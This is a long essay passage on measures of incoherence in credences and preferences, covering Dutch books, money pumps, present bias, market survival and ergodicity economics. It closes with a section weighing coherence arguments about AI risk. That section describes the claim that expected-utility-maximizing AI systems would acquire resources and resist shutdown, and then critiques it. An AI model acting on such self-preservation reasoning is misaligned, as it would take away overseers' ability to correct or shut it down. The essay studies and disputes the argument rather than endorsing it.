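De Bona's *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* applies these measures to conflicting medical opinions. One doctor thinks that at least 60 per cent of patients with a disease have both of two symptoms. A second thinks that at least 50 per cent have only the first symptom, and a third thinks that at most 80 per cent have the first. The first two opinions imply that at least 110 per cent of patients have the first symptom. Moving each figure by ten points, to 50, 40 and 90, restores coherence. The third opinion contributes to the conflict even though the first two are already incoherent without it. If the first two doctors settled on 50 per cent each, they would imply that every patient has the first symptom, which contradicts the third doctor's maximum of 80 per cent.

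### What to divide by

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, treat each bet as an investment by both sides and divide the sure loss by what one side puts in. For a £1 ticket at 60p, the agent puts in 60p and the bookmaker puts in the other 40p of the prize. The original example then has at least four degrees of incoherence:

| Divide the 20p loss by | Amount | Result |
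|---|---|---|
| The total of the stakes | £2.00 | 0.10 |
| The largest stake | £1.00 | 0.20 |
| What the agent puts in | £1.20 | 0.17 |
| What the bookmaker puts in | £0.80 | 0.25 |

The choice of what to divide the guaranteed loss by can change which of two agents counts as more incoherent. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes will occur. One agent has a credence of 0.5 in each, and another has credences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. If we divide by what the agent puts in, both score 1/3. If we divide by what the bookmaker puts in, the first still scores 1/3 but the second scores 3/7, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane show in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (1999). The bookmaker gets this higher return by taking the second agent's bets on only the first two outcomes.

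Dividing by the total stakes also hides some incoherence. If the original agent also has credences of 0.6 in B and 0.6 in not-B, where B has nothing to do with A, its score stays at 0.1, because the second Dutch book doubles both the loss and the stakes. Dividing by the largest stake gives 0.4, twice what that measure gives for the credences in A and not-A alone. De Bona and Finger's theorem also shows that this measure equals the smallest possible *sum* of the differences from coherent credences. It seems better for judging an agent's credences as a whole.

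### Does it help to be less incoherent?

The philosopher Julia Staffel argues that people who can't achieve perfect coherence still benefit from getting closer to it. An agent that moves its credences straight towards the nearest coherent ones reduces its sure loss and, by measures such as the Brier score, becomes more accurate whatever the truth is.

Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, objects that a smaller sure loss doesn't always mean better choices. Joshua has a credence of 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails, and knows that the coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. Suppose he can choose a bet that pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, or one that loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. If he relies on his current credence in heads, he takes the second bet, which is worth 4.6 on average by the true chances. If he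 moves towards 0.5 and 0.5 and his credence in heads rises above 1/3, he takes the first, which is worth only 3.8. Moving towards 0.2 and 0.8 instead reduces his sure loss just as well and never leads him to a worse choice in bets like this one.

Konek concludes that we should measure the practical value of credences by how well they guide decisions, and shows that a version of Staffel's argument survives this change. If the measures of accuracy and guidance are similar enough, some way of becoming more coherent guarantees improvement in both. But an agent with good evidence may do better by following the evidence than by taking the shortest route to coherence.

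An incoherent agent also needs a way to update, but conditionalization assumes coherent credences. *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel, 2021) extends Lewis's Dutch book argument to incoherent agents. Schervish and colleagues had already found one case where the usual formula doesn't make the agent more exploitable. Suppose an agent's credences in three exclusive outcomes, one of which must occur, are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. If it prices a bet on the second outcome, conditional on the first not occurring, at 0.3/(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.5, the bookmaker's guaranteed rate of profit doesn't rise.

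### Measuring forecasts and updates

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) calculated the sure loss per unit staked for 15 language models that forecast share returns, asking about each event in a separate session. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two neighbouring ranges of returns but 0.8167 for the two ranges combined, which guarantees a bookmaker about 1.1 cents per dollar staked. The average loss per dollar ranged from 0.2 cents for the most coherent model to 20 cents for the least coherent. The more coherent models were usually more accurate as well, although accuracy varied much less than coherence.

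That correlation is useful, but coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150 per cent is perfectly coherent. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, gives an example of a predictor that is calibrated but incoherent. Suppose A is true half the time, and the predictor gives A a probability of 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false, but always gives not-A a probability of 1/2. Each answer, taken by itself, matches the long-run frequencies, but the two never add up to 1.

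Incoherence over time can be measured by how much of an agent's wealth a bookmaker is sure to be able to take. In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) compare an agent's current prediction with its expected future prediction, which is the average of the predictions it might make after learning something, weighted by how likely it thinks each is. Let D be the total variation distance between the two, meaning the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event. They prove that the largest sure loss is D/(1 + D) of the agent's wealth.

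Suppose an agent gives H a probability of 0.6 now, but its expected future probability is 0.5, so D is 0.1. The bookmaker makes three trades for each £1 ticket on H:

1. It sells the agent the ticket for 60p.
2. It pays the agent 50p for a promise to hand over whatever the ticket is worth to the agent after the update.
3. After the update, it buys the ticket back at that price.

The last payment cancels the promised one, so the agent loses 10p per ticket. The loss is limited because the agent must be able to cover the most it might owe at any time. If it starts with £1 and the tickets pay £a in total, it has £(1 − 0.1a) left after the first two trades and might owe £a. So a can be at most 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and the agent loses at most about 9 per cent of its wealth. A bookmaker who could do this on ten successive updates would take over 60 per cent of it.

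Reason and colleagues also tested whether incoherence affects a model's choice of which data to collect next. Two formulas for the value of new data always give the same result if a model is coherent. For the approximate models they tested, the formulas led to different choices in 26 to 80 per cent of decisions. More incoherent models were more prone to such disagreements, but the loss from a disagreement depended mainly on the model's accuracy and was uncorrelated with its incoherence.

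### Inconsistent shopping

For preferences, economists often start from purchases. Suppose a shopper buys one basket in week 1 and another in week 2, when prices have changed:

| | Cost in week 1 | Cost in week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Basket bought in week 1 | £11 | £7 |
| Basket bought in week 2 | £8 | £9 |

Each week she bought the basket that cost more, so her purchases reveal a cycle of preferences. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases fits some utility function on which more is better exactly when it contains no such cycle. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, explains the theorem and the efficiency index that Afriat later built on it.

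The index measures how much we must shrink the shopper's budgets to remove every cycle. In week 2 she spent £9, and the other basket cost £7. If we count a basket as affordable only when it costs less than 7/9 of what she spent, the week 2 purchase no longer reveals a preference and the cycle disappears. Her index is therefore 7/9, or about 0.78, where 1 is normally a perfect score. Andrews notes a flaw in the index, which can be 1 despite a cycle if the alternative costs exactly as much as the chosen basket.

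Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum proposed the money pump index in 2011. In week 1 the shopper paid £3 more than the other basket would have cost, so she apparently values the swap at £3 or more. In week 2 she paid £2 more for the reverse swap. An arbitrageur who charged her for both swaps would make £5 and leave her with the basket she started with. The index divides the £5 by the £20 she spent, which gives 0.25. It is positive for every cycle, but Andrews points out that it can jump when a basket changes only slightly.

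Echenique and his colleagues applied the index to American supermarket records. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, finds cycles in the purchases of 396 of the 494 households in these data. The average index for those 396 households was only about 6 per cent, so inconsistency was common but fairly mild. Even this figure may overstate the inconsistency, since a household's tastes can change over two years. The average is hard to calculate, because 25 purchases allow over a trillion possible cycles of length ten. Echenique and his colleagues used only short cycles, but Kader's method, which samples cycles of every length, gives similar results.

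Purchases without a cycle can still violate expected utility theory. Suppose a coin is fair, and tickets that pay £1 on heads cost 48p while tickets that pay £1 on tails cost 40p. Someone buys ten heads tickets and five tails tickets for £6.80. A single purchase can't form a cycle, so Afriat's index is 1. But five heads tickets and ten tails tickets would have given the same chances of the same prizes for £6.40.

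Echenique, Taisuke Imai and Kota Saito measure such failures by how much we must change the agent's beliefs, utilities or perceived prices for the choices to maximize expected utility. Here the heads ticket costs 1.2 times as much, so the purchase makes sense only if the buyer treats heads as at least 1.2 times as likely as tails. Their measure is 0.2. In three large experiments, they found that many people's choices fitted some utility function but not expected utility.

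### Present bias

An agent can satisfy every axiom at each moment and still be exploitable, because its preferences change predictably. Whether this happens depends on how it discounts the future. An exponential discounter multiplies the utility of an outcome t days away by δᵗ, where δ is between 0 and 1. As two outcomes come closer, their values grow in the same proportion, so their order never changes. A present-biased agent also multiplies the utility of everything later than today by β, which is less than 1.

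Suppose β is 0.7, and δ is so close to 1 that we can ignore it. The effort of a visit to the gym lowers utility by 6 units on the day, and the benefit raises it by 8 the day after. The evening before, the visit is worth 0.7 × (8 − 6) = 1.4, so the agent plans to go. When the time comes, it is worth 0.7 × 8 − 6 = −0.4, so the agent stays at home.

A naive agent doesn't foresee this. If a month's membership allows ten such visits, she will pay up to 14 units today and then never go. A sophisticated agent foresees it, so she won't buy an ordinary membership, but she may pay to bind herself. Suppose the gym charges her 1.5 units the evening before and returns 0.5 if she turns up. The refund makes the visit worth 0.1 when the time comes, so she goes. In advance the deal is worth 0.7 × (0.5 + 8 − 6) − 1.5 = 0.25, so she accepts. She has paid 1 unit for a visit she could have made for free, much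 as the coffee drinker in the Upfront pump paid to keep her coffee, except that her payment helps with a real problem of self-control.

### Gyms, loans and competition

In 2006, Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier published a study of 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Members who paid a flat fee of over $70 a month went about 4.3 times a month, paying more than $17 per visit, although they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 per visit. On average, the passes would have saved them about $600 over their membership. Members also typically waited more than two months after their last visit before cancelling. A sophisticated member might choose a flat fee deliberately, because it makes each further visit free, but this doesn't explain the delay in cancelling. DellaVigna and Malmendier think that overconfidence about either future self-control or future efficiency explains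 the results best.

Paul Heidhues and Botond Kőszegi showed in 2010 how lenders can exploit the same mistake, even when competition reduces their profits to zero. Suppose a lender offers £100 now in return for either £70.50 next month or £100 the month after, and the borrower values money in proportion to its amount. If her β is 0.7, then next month the later payment will feel like £70, so she will postpone rather than pay £70.50. But if she expects her β to be even 0.71, she predicts that the later payment will feel like £71 and that she will repay early. By overestimating her β by 0.01, she underestimates her repayment by £29.50.

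Apart from interest, the lender only breaks even, but it has to offer such terms to attract borrowers who believe they will repay early. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's full model, these borrowers borrow too much and repay too late, and even those who are only slightly naive suffer large welfare losses. Banning large penalties for postponing small repayments can make them better off.

David Laibson and Leeat Yariv reached a more reassuring conclusion about competitive markets in their 2007 working paper *Safety in Markets*. They allowed for consumers whose preferences change over time and who mispredict their own behaviour. As long as preferences are separable over time, nobody in equilibrium makes a series of trades that simply leaves them with less than they started with. If one firm could make a sure profit from such trades, a rival would offer the consumer better terms.

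The two results are compatible because they concern different harms and different markets. Laibson and Yariv rule out pure losses, but a consumer who avoids them can still borrow too much or save too little. Their consumers can also trade with anyone at any time, whereas Heidhues and Kőszegi's borrowers can't turn to another lender after signing. If the borrower in the example could refinance, a rival could lend her £70.50 when the first payment came due and ask for slightly more a month later. The first lender would then lose almost £30 on every loan and would have to withdraw the offer. Competition's protection of present-biased people therefore depends on whether they can still switch when the costly choice arrives, and on whether they notice that they should.

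## Long-run wealth, market selection and ergodicity economics

Competition protects present-biased consumers only in some markets. Economists have made the bolder claim that competition removes firms and investors who choose badly, so the survivors behave as if they were rational. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, trace the idea to Armen Alchian in 1950 and Milton Friedman in 1953. Alchian, the more cautious of the two, thought that realized profits determine which firms stay in business, however they made those profits, and that a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, even if no firm is doing its best.

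The claim needs qualifying for firms. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999 that the policy that maximizes a firm's expected profits does not give it the best chance of survival. A firm that follows this policy keeps only limited reserves and pays any surplus to its owners, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. The clearest results concern investors.

### Two investors and a coin

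Suppose Ann and Ben bet with each other on a fair coin, round after round. Ann's credence in heads is 0.5, which is correct, and Ben's is 0.6. Each round they put all their money into tickets that pay £1 on heads and tickets that pay £1 on tails. Both have logarithmic utility, so doubling their money always adds the same amount of utility.

An investor like this divides the money in proportion to their credences, whatever the tickets cost. If someone with credence q in heads spends a share a of their money on heads tickets, their expected utility is

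q × ln(a) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − a) + a term that depends only on their wealth and the prices

which is highest when a equals q. So Ann spends half her money on each kind of ticket, and Ben spends 60 per cent of his on heads. If they start with £50 each, they spend £55 on heads and £45 on tails. With 100 tickets of each kind, the prices are 55p and 45p, which are averages of the two investors' credences, weighted by their wealth.

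| | Ann has | Ben has | Ratio of Ann's wealth to Ben's |
|---|---|---|---|
| After heads | £45.45 | £54.55 | multiplied by 5/6 |
| After tails | £55.56 | £44.44 | multiplied by 5/4 |

One head and one tail together multiply the ratio by 25/24, so Ann gains on Ben by about 2 per cent a round. The prices cancel out of the ratio, so this rate stays the same however rich either becomes.

The general formula uses relative entropy, a measure of how far an investor's credences p are from the true probabilities q:

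I = the sum, over all states s, of q(s) × ln(q(s)/p(s))

Relative entropy is 0 when the credences are exactly right and positive otherwise. If we divide one investor's wealth by another's, the logarithm of the result changes each round, on average, by the difference between their relative entropies. Ann's relative entropy is 0 and Ben's is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.020. After 100 rounds Ann typically has about eight times as much as Ben, and after 500 rounds about 27,000 times as much. But with luck Ben can stay ahead for a long time, and he still has a 14 per cent chance of being ahead after 100 rounds.

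In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) point out that this process matches conditionalization. If an observer is unsure whether the coin's chance of heads is 0.5 or 0.6, their credences in the two hypotheses change with each toss exactly as Ann's and Ben's shares of the wealth do, and the price of a heads ticket equals the observer's credence in heads. The price can settle only at a credence that one of the bettors holds, just as the observer can settle only on a hypothesis they started with. If someone with a credence of 0.7 took Ann's place, Ben would end up with nearly all the money and the price would settle at 60p.

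### What the theorems require

Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved a similar result for agents who choose how much to save. Among agents with the same discount factor, those who make accurate predictions drive out those who don't. In a paper of 2006, Blume and Easley extended the result to a wide class of economies that meet three conditions:

- Complete markets: people can trade on every possible state.
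- Equal patience: everyone discounts the future at the same rate.
- Bounded total wealth: the total available to everyone neither grows without limit nor shrinks towards nothing.

Under these conditions, attitudes to risk make no difference to who survives. Ben is certain that heads will come up 60 per cent of the time in the long run, so he gives probability 0 to the infinite sequences in which the proportion settles at a half. He is therefore willing to trade everything he would own in those sequences for more in the sequences he considers possible. Ann makes the opposite trade, and the proportion of heads does settle at a half.

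Ben is coherent, and nobody has made a Dutch book against him. His credences obey the laws of probability, he maximizes expected utility, and he judges each trade to be a good one. But he is wrong about the coin, and that error is enough to ruin him in the market.

Ann can lose out to Ben even when her beliefs are correct if she is less patient. Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index, which is the logarithm of the trader's discount factor minus the relative entropy of their beliefs. If a trader's index is below the highest one, their share of wealth tends towards zero. Suppose Ann's discount factor is 0.95 and Ben's is 0.98, so that each round she spends 5 per cent of her wealth and he spends 2 per cent. Her index is −0.051 and his is −0.041, so his share of wealth tends towards 100 per cent and the price of a heads ticket settles at his mistaken 60p. Ann hasn't made a mistake,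 because she preferred to spend her money early.

### How mistaken investors survive

Mistakes can also help an investor directly. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991), in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, studied traders who misjudge how variable returns are. As long as their trades don't affect prices, these traders can earn higher expected returns than rational investors, and the probability that they eventually hold most of the wealth can be close to 1. This might happen because investors who are more cautious than someone with logarithmic utility hold fewer shares than would make their wealth grow fastest, and underestimating the risk moves them closer to that number. Blume and Easley object that the result depends largely on prices being fixed. If the mistaken traders came to dominate a real market, prices would reflect their mistakes and rational traders might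 profit from them.

Blume and Easley give their own examples of incomplete markets in which optimists push up the price of an asset and rational traders respond by spending more now and saving less. That is the best choice for the rational traders, but over time the optimists end up with the wealth.

Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, shows that investors with mistaken beliefs can survive even in complete markets. When such an investor is nearly broke, other investors' beliefs determine prices, so he sees bargains and expects high returns. If that leads him to save enough, he can make up for his bad bets.

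Standard expected utility theory doesn't allow this, because the curvature of the utility function determines both how cautious people are and how willing they are to postpone spending. Borovička's agents have recursive preferences, which separate the two. QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* gives formulas for who survives. When total income hardly fluctuates, they imply that a mistaken agent coexists with an accurate one if

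willingness to postpone spending > 1 + 1/(risk aversion)

where the left-hand side measures how strongly an agent shifts spending into the future when returns rise. An agent with a risk aversion of 10 therefore needs a willingness above 1.1, however wrong its beliefs are. Under standard expected utility theory that willingness would be 1/10, and in general it is 1/(risk aversion), which can never meet the condition. The cost of the extra freedom is that these agents can care about *when* they learn how a gamble turned out, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem rules out.

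### Investors who learn

Ann and Ben never change their minds, but Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, study investors who do and who want their wealth to grow as fast as possible. They define an investor's regret as how much higher the logarithm of the investor's wealth would have been under the best fixed division of the money, chosen in hindsight. If two investors start with equal wealth, the logarithm of the ratio of their wealth equals the difference between their regrets. An investor therefore survives only if their regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than a constant.

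If a Bayesian considers a finite list of hypotheses about the coin and the truth is on the list, her expected regret never exceeds a fixed limit. Suppose her rival uses a "no-regret" learning rule, which guarantees that regret per round shrinks towards zero. With a good rule of this kind, total regret grows only as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, but it grows without limit, so the rival eventually loses everything to the Bayesian.

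The result reverses if the Bayesian's hypotheses don't include the true one. A Bayesian who thinks the coin's chance of heads is either 0.55 or 0.7 becomes certain of 0.55 and keeps losing about 0.5 per cent a round to anyone who learns that the coin is fair. Easley and colleagues prove that tiny random errors in updating are just as ruinous.

Both investors can be perfectly coherent, so this does not show an advantage for incoherent learners. Easley and colleagues note that one standard no-regret rule is equivalent to conditionalizing on a uniform prior over every possible probability. For a coin, this means having a credence of (h + 1)/(n + 2) in heads after h heads in n tosses. When both investors are coherent, which one survives depends on the hypotheses they started with.

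### A coin that ruins most players

Ann's way of dividing her money is an example of the Kelly rule, which maximizes the expected growth rate of wealth. John Kelly published the rule in 1956. The physicist Ole Peters has made growth rates the basis of a wider criticism of economics, which he calls ergodicity economics.

His standard example is a fair coin that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. The average of the two is 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. After two rounds, a player who began with £100 has £225, £90, £90 or £36. The average is £110.25, but three of the four equally likely results are losses. In the long run, heads and tails come up about equally often, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5 per cent a round. After 100 rounds, average wealth is about £13,150, but a typical player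 has 52p and only 14 per cent of players have more than they started with.

Physicists call a quantity ergodic if its average over all possible states equals its average over time in a single system. Changes in wealth are not ergodic in this game, because a few enormous fortunes raise the average across players but leave everyone else no richer.

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a version in which the player chooses what fraction of their wealth to stake each round. Staking everything maximizes average wealth, but staking a quarter maximizes the growth rate. With a quarter staked, a head and a tail together multiply wealth by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, so £100 typically becomes £186 after 100 rounds. The example matters for reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems by reward, because the usual aim of that training is to maximize the average total reward.

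### A rival to expected utility?

In *The ergodicity problem in economics*, Peters accuses economists of averaging over possible outcomes when they should have asked what happens to one person over time. *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) compares this averaging to assuming infinitely many parallel universes. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018), Peters and Alexander Adamou argue that expected utility can rise by 5 per cent a round while the utility of any individual gambler falls.

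This is a good objection to maximizing expected *money* in repeated gambles, but expected utility theory leaves open how utility rises with money. The agent with square-root utility from an earlier section would narrowly refuse Peters's coin, since one round multiplies its expected utility by 0.9997. An agent with logarithmic utility would refuse more firmly.

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, replied that Peters had misunderstood the theory, since maximizing growth in a game like this is a case of maximizing expected utility. As Collins explains in *Risk and loss aversion in ergodicity economics*, someone who maximizes growth and someone with logarithmic utility do the same calculation. For Peters's coin it is

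0.5 × ln(1.5) + 0.5 × ln(0.6) ≈ −0.053

which is both the change in expected utility and the long-run growth rate per round. Peters and Adamou accept the connection. They regard the growth rate as the explanation of why a person would have that utility function.

The theories do give different advice when the setting changes. Peters recommends logarithmic utility if gambles multiply wealth, but linear utility if they add fixed amounts. Suppose someone with £1,000 can take an even chance of winning £500 or losing £400. If later gambles will also be for fixed sums, Peters's agent accepts, because the gamble gains £50 on average. If the stakes will always be proportional to wealth, the agent refuses the same gamble. An agent with a fixed utility function for its wealth after the gamble can't make both choices, unless the outcomes also include the future opportunities that come with the money.

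This difference may help explain why some critics call the theories equivalent, while Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, conclude that growth-optimal approaches are always incompatible with expected utility theory. Ford and Kay also regard ergodicity economics as old-fashioned growth optimization with a new metaphysical justification.

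Maximizing growth is too narrow as advice. A person who has £100 and needs £150 for a train home tonight should stake everything on Peters's coin, because staking a quarter of the money would win only £12.50. Expected utility theory can accommodate that preference, but a rule that always maximizes growth can't.

Peters's example does expose an assumption in some coherence arguments. *Function-Coherent Gambles with Non-Additive Sequential Dynamics* (2025) examines a theory of coherence in which two acceptable gambles must also be acceptable together, much like the Packaging premise in Dutch book arguments. The theory combines gambles by adding their payoffs, which works for bets of fixed size, but proportional gains and losses compound. A 50 per cent gain and a 40 per cent loss add up to a 10 per cent gain, but a player who experiences one after the other ends up 10 per cent poorer. *Capital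 Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) extends the growth criterion to games by treating each possible reply to the other players as a gamble that takes a certain amount of time.

### The Copenhagen experiments

Even if the mathematics of ergodicity economics is correct, it may not describe how people behave. In *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023), the economist Alexis Akira Toda criticises the programme for producing few testable implications. But it does make one clear prediction, that people will become more cautious when gambles multiply their wealth than when gambles add to it.

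*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2021) tested this in Copenhagen with 18 participants, each given 1,000 kroner (about $155) on each of two days. On one day, each of nine images added or subtracted a fixed sum. On the other, nine different images multiplied wealth by factors from about a half to about two. Participants first watched the images change their wealth, then made 312 choices between gambles, each an even chance of one of two images. They didn't see the results as they played, but ten of the gambles they chose counted at the end of the day. Their choices fitted a roughly linear utility function on the additive day and a roughly logarithmic one on the multiplicative day.

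The sample was small, and critics pointed out that the two days may have differed in other ways, including how much wealth participants expected to have and how clear the outcomes were. In *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022) also found more caution with multiplicative gambles, but only when participants had to decide quickly.

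Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, ran a larger, preregistered version, with Peters among the authors. This time participants saw their wealth change after every choice, and their pay depended on the final total. The team estimated each person's risk aversion for additive and multiplicative gambles, on a scale where 0 means linear utility and 1 means logarithmic utility. Ergodicity economics predicts 0 for additive gambles and 1 for multiplicative ones, while the rival model predicts the same number for both. After 58 participants, the evidence favoured ergodicity economics by more than 10 to 1, the threshold the team had set for stopping.

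This is strong evidence that people adapt to the kind of gamble they face, but weaker evidence against expected utility theory, because the rival model applies one utility function to a participant's *current* wealth in the game, while their pay depends on *final* wealth. Suppose a participant has logarithmic utility for the final total, holds 1,000 points, and faces an even chance of gaining or losing 400. If later gambles will multiply whatever she has, she would give up about 83 points to avoid the risk. If they will instead add about 10,000 points regardless of this gamble's outcome, she would give up only about 7. The same utility function would therefore make her look nearly risk-neutral in the additive session and logarithmic in the multiplicative one. Participants had only 2.2 seconds to make each choice, so few can have worked this out, but they could have had a rough sense of how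 much they were still going to win.

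## Coherence theorems in arguments about AI risk

Economists have argued that markets remove investors who choose badly. Writers on AI risk make a similar prediction about AI systems, with training and redesign in place of competition. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will pursue a dominated strategy in some situations.
2. Sufficiently capable AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
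3. Such systems will therefore behave as if they maximize expected utility.
4. Systems that maximize expected utility pursue goals, and most goals give them a reason to acquire resources and resist shutdown.

Benavoli and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of the last point: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in 2007 and 2008. He thought that any system without a utility function would have vulnerabilities that made it lose resources for nothing. In his example, someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides.

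Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), which describes a "large family of coherence theorems" with a common lesson. One of his examples is a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he pays $1 million for a transplant that saves one child but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could have saved two more lives and spent $900,000 less by buying the machine instead. If no such improvement is possible, he behaves as if he had put a consistent price on a life, setting aside complications with options too large for his budget.

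The same reasoning applies to several goods at once. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She swaps all eight apples for two oranges, then swaps one orange for two apples and another for three. She now has five apples and one orange, so she would have been better off not trading, however she values oranges. But an agent that is undecided about how to value apples against oranges can also avoid such losses, by picking an exchange rate arbitrarily and sticking to it.

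### What the cited theorems prove

In 2023, Thornley went through the theorems that writers cite for the claim about dominated strategies. He found that none of them implies it.

| Result | Assumes | Concludes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Four axioms for preferences over lotteries, including completeness | The agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility | Any link to dominated strategies |
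| Savage | Postulates for preferences over acts, including completeness | The same, with probabilities derived from preferences | Any link to dominated strategies |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Axioms for preferences over propositions, including completeness | The agent can be represented as maximizing desirability | Any link to dominated strategies |
| Dutch books | The agent bets according to its credences | Incoherent credences or updating plans allow a sure loss | Any constraint on preferences |
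| Cox | Conditions on degrees of plausibility | Plausibilities can be rescaled into probabilities | Preferences and losses |
| Complete class | Complete and transitive preferences | Undominated policies maximize expected utility for some prior | A reason to have such preferences |

Omohundro offered his own derivation, but Thornley points out that it leaves out completeness, so an agent with no cycles in its preferences may still lack a single ranking of its options. Money-pump arguments for completeness need further premises, and such arguments fail against an agent that follows Thornley's policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down.

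Critics replied that every theorem has assumptions, and that a theorem about exploitation is easy to prove. Suppose an agent has a price for every possible swap, and will pay £2 to swap X for Y and £1 to swap Y for Z. If no cycle of swaps can lose it money, it must demand at least £3 to swap Z for X, so these preferences don't form a cycle. This is a theorem, but it assumes completeness by giving the agent exactly one price for each swap.

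A stronger reply is that only outward behaviour matters. Yudkowsky says that a machine will still look coherent if it goes in circles in ways too subtle for people to notice. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, also wants to predict what AI systems will do, whatever happens inside them. He suspects that the exploitation argument for completeness succeeds for this purpose, though he doesn't argue the point in detail. An agent following Thornley's policy can look, on any one run, as if its preferences were complete, but gaps in its preferences can still affect whether a small incentive would lead it to resist shutdown.

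### A game with a hidden number

The forum post *Let's look for coherence theorems* makes the claim about dominated strategies precise and proves it false in general. It considers a player who makes a series of moves without knowing some hidden fact, which serves as the state. In this setting, the claim is that every undominated strategy maximizes expected utility for some probabilities and utilities.

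In the counterexample, the hidden fact is a whole number. The player can either name a number or decline to play, and a player who names a number wins unless it is the hidden one. Declining is undominated, because any number the player names might be the hidden one. But declining can't maximize expected utility. Any probability distribution over the whole numbers makes some of them as improbable as we like, so naming a sufficiently improbable number has higher expected utility than declining, however bad it is to lose.

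This requires infinitely many numbers. With ten equally likely numbers, declining maximizes expected utility for anyone who considers losing more than nine times as bad as winning is good. The counterexample is also compatible with lexicographic utilities, which are more general. Declining is the better choice under these utilities if the player gives every number some chance and considers losing infinitely bad, as the candy lover considered death.

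According to the post, the complete class theorem proves the conjecture for games in which only the first move matters. The result must assume finitely many options, since otherwise the player could name the hidden number in one move. The post leaves open whether the conjecture holds for longer games with a fixed turn limit.

One commenter objected that domination is too strict a test, because someone who refuses every bet they could lose passes up favourable bets. The post's author replied that calling a bet favourable presupposes the probabilities that the theorem was supposed to derive.

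### Would capable AI systems avoid exploitation?

Bales sets out the case that AI systems will become immune to exploitation. Developers work hard to make systems competent, less competent systems are abandoned, and AI itself increasingly helps with the work. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, these pressures should make systems harder to exploit. Bales accepts that some such pressure exists but doubts that it leads to complete immunity.

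Competitive institutions survive without coherent preferences. Suppose two of a company's three directors prefer X to Y, a different two prefer Y to Z, and the remaining pair prefer Z to X. Majority voting then gives the board cyclic preferences, although no director has them. Companies keep voting this way, presumably because the danger is small or the benefits of voting this way outweigh it.

Bales thinks the benefits of immunity are limited for AI systems too. A money pump does no harm unless someone knows the system's preferences, has the goods to trade and wants to exploit it. Such a person could also use lies, threats or superior knowledge, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against those. Making a system immune also takes effort that developers could put into other abilities, such as understanding financial markets, and calculating expected utility exactly becomes intractable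 when a system distinguishes enough possibilities.

These drawbacks are a good reason not to expect perfect coherence, but they matter less for approximate coherence. Bales himself suggests a weaker prediction, that AI systems will move closer to maximizing expected utility, especially in common situations and where people are likely to exploit them. The language models that Andrews and Sarkar tested fit this prediction fairly well, since their coherence usually correlated with accuracy but was never perfect.

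It is less clear whether an incoherent system would want to reform itself. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, the system must be able to detect the problem and change its preferences, and the likely losses must be large enough to matter to it. It must also regard the loss as a reason to change. A system that pays a cent to go round a cycle might instead infer that losing the cent was good, since every trade along the way was an improvement.

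That inference seems strained for a system that also prefers having the cent. But to remove the cycle, the system would have to give up some preference, and its existing preferences count against each way of doing so. In an example from Bales, a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and builds a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will pay to swap C for A, even though the original system prefers C to A. Grace concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence, but that it may often be too weak to matter.

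### From utility functions to goals

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that coherence doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour. His reason is that any behaviour maximizes some utility function over histories, which is also why unlimited redescription of outcomes is a problem. For example, a robot that lies on the floor twitching maximizes a utility function that ranks exactly those twitches highest. So if the utility function can be anything, learning that a system maximizes expected utility doesn't help us predict what it will do.

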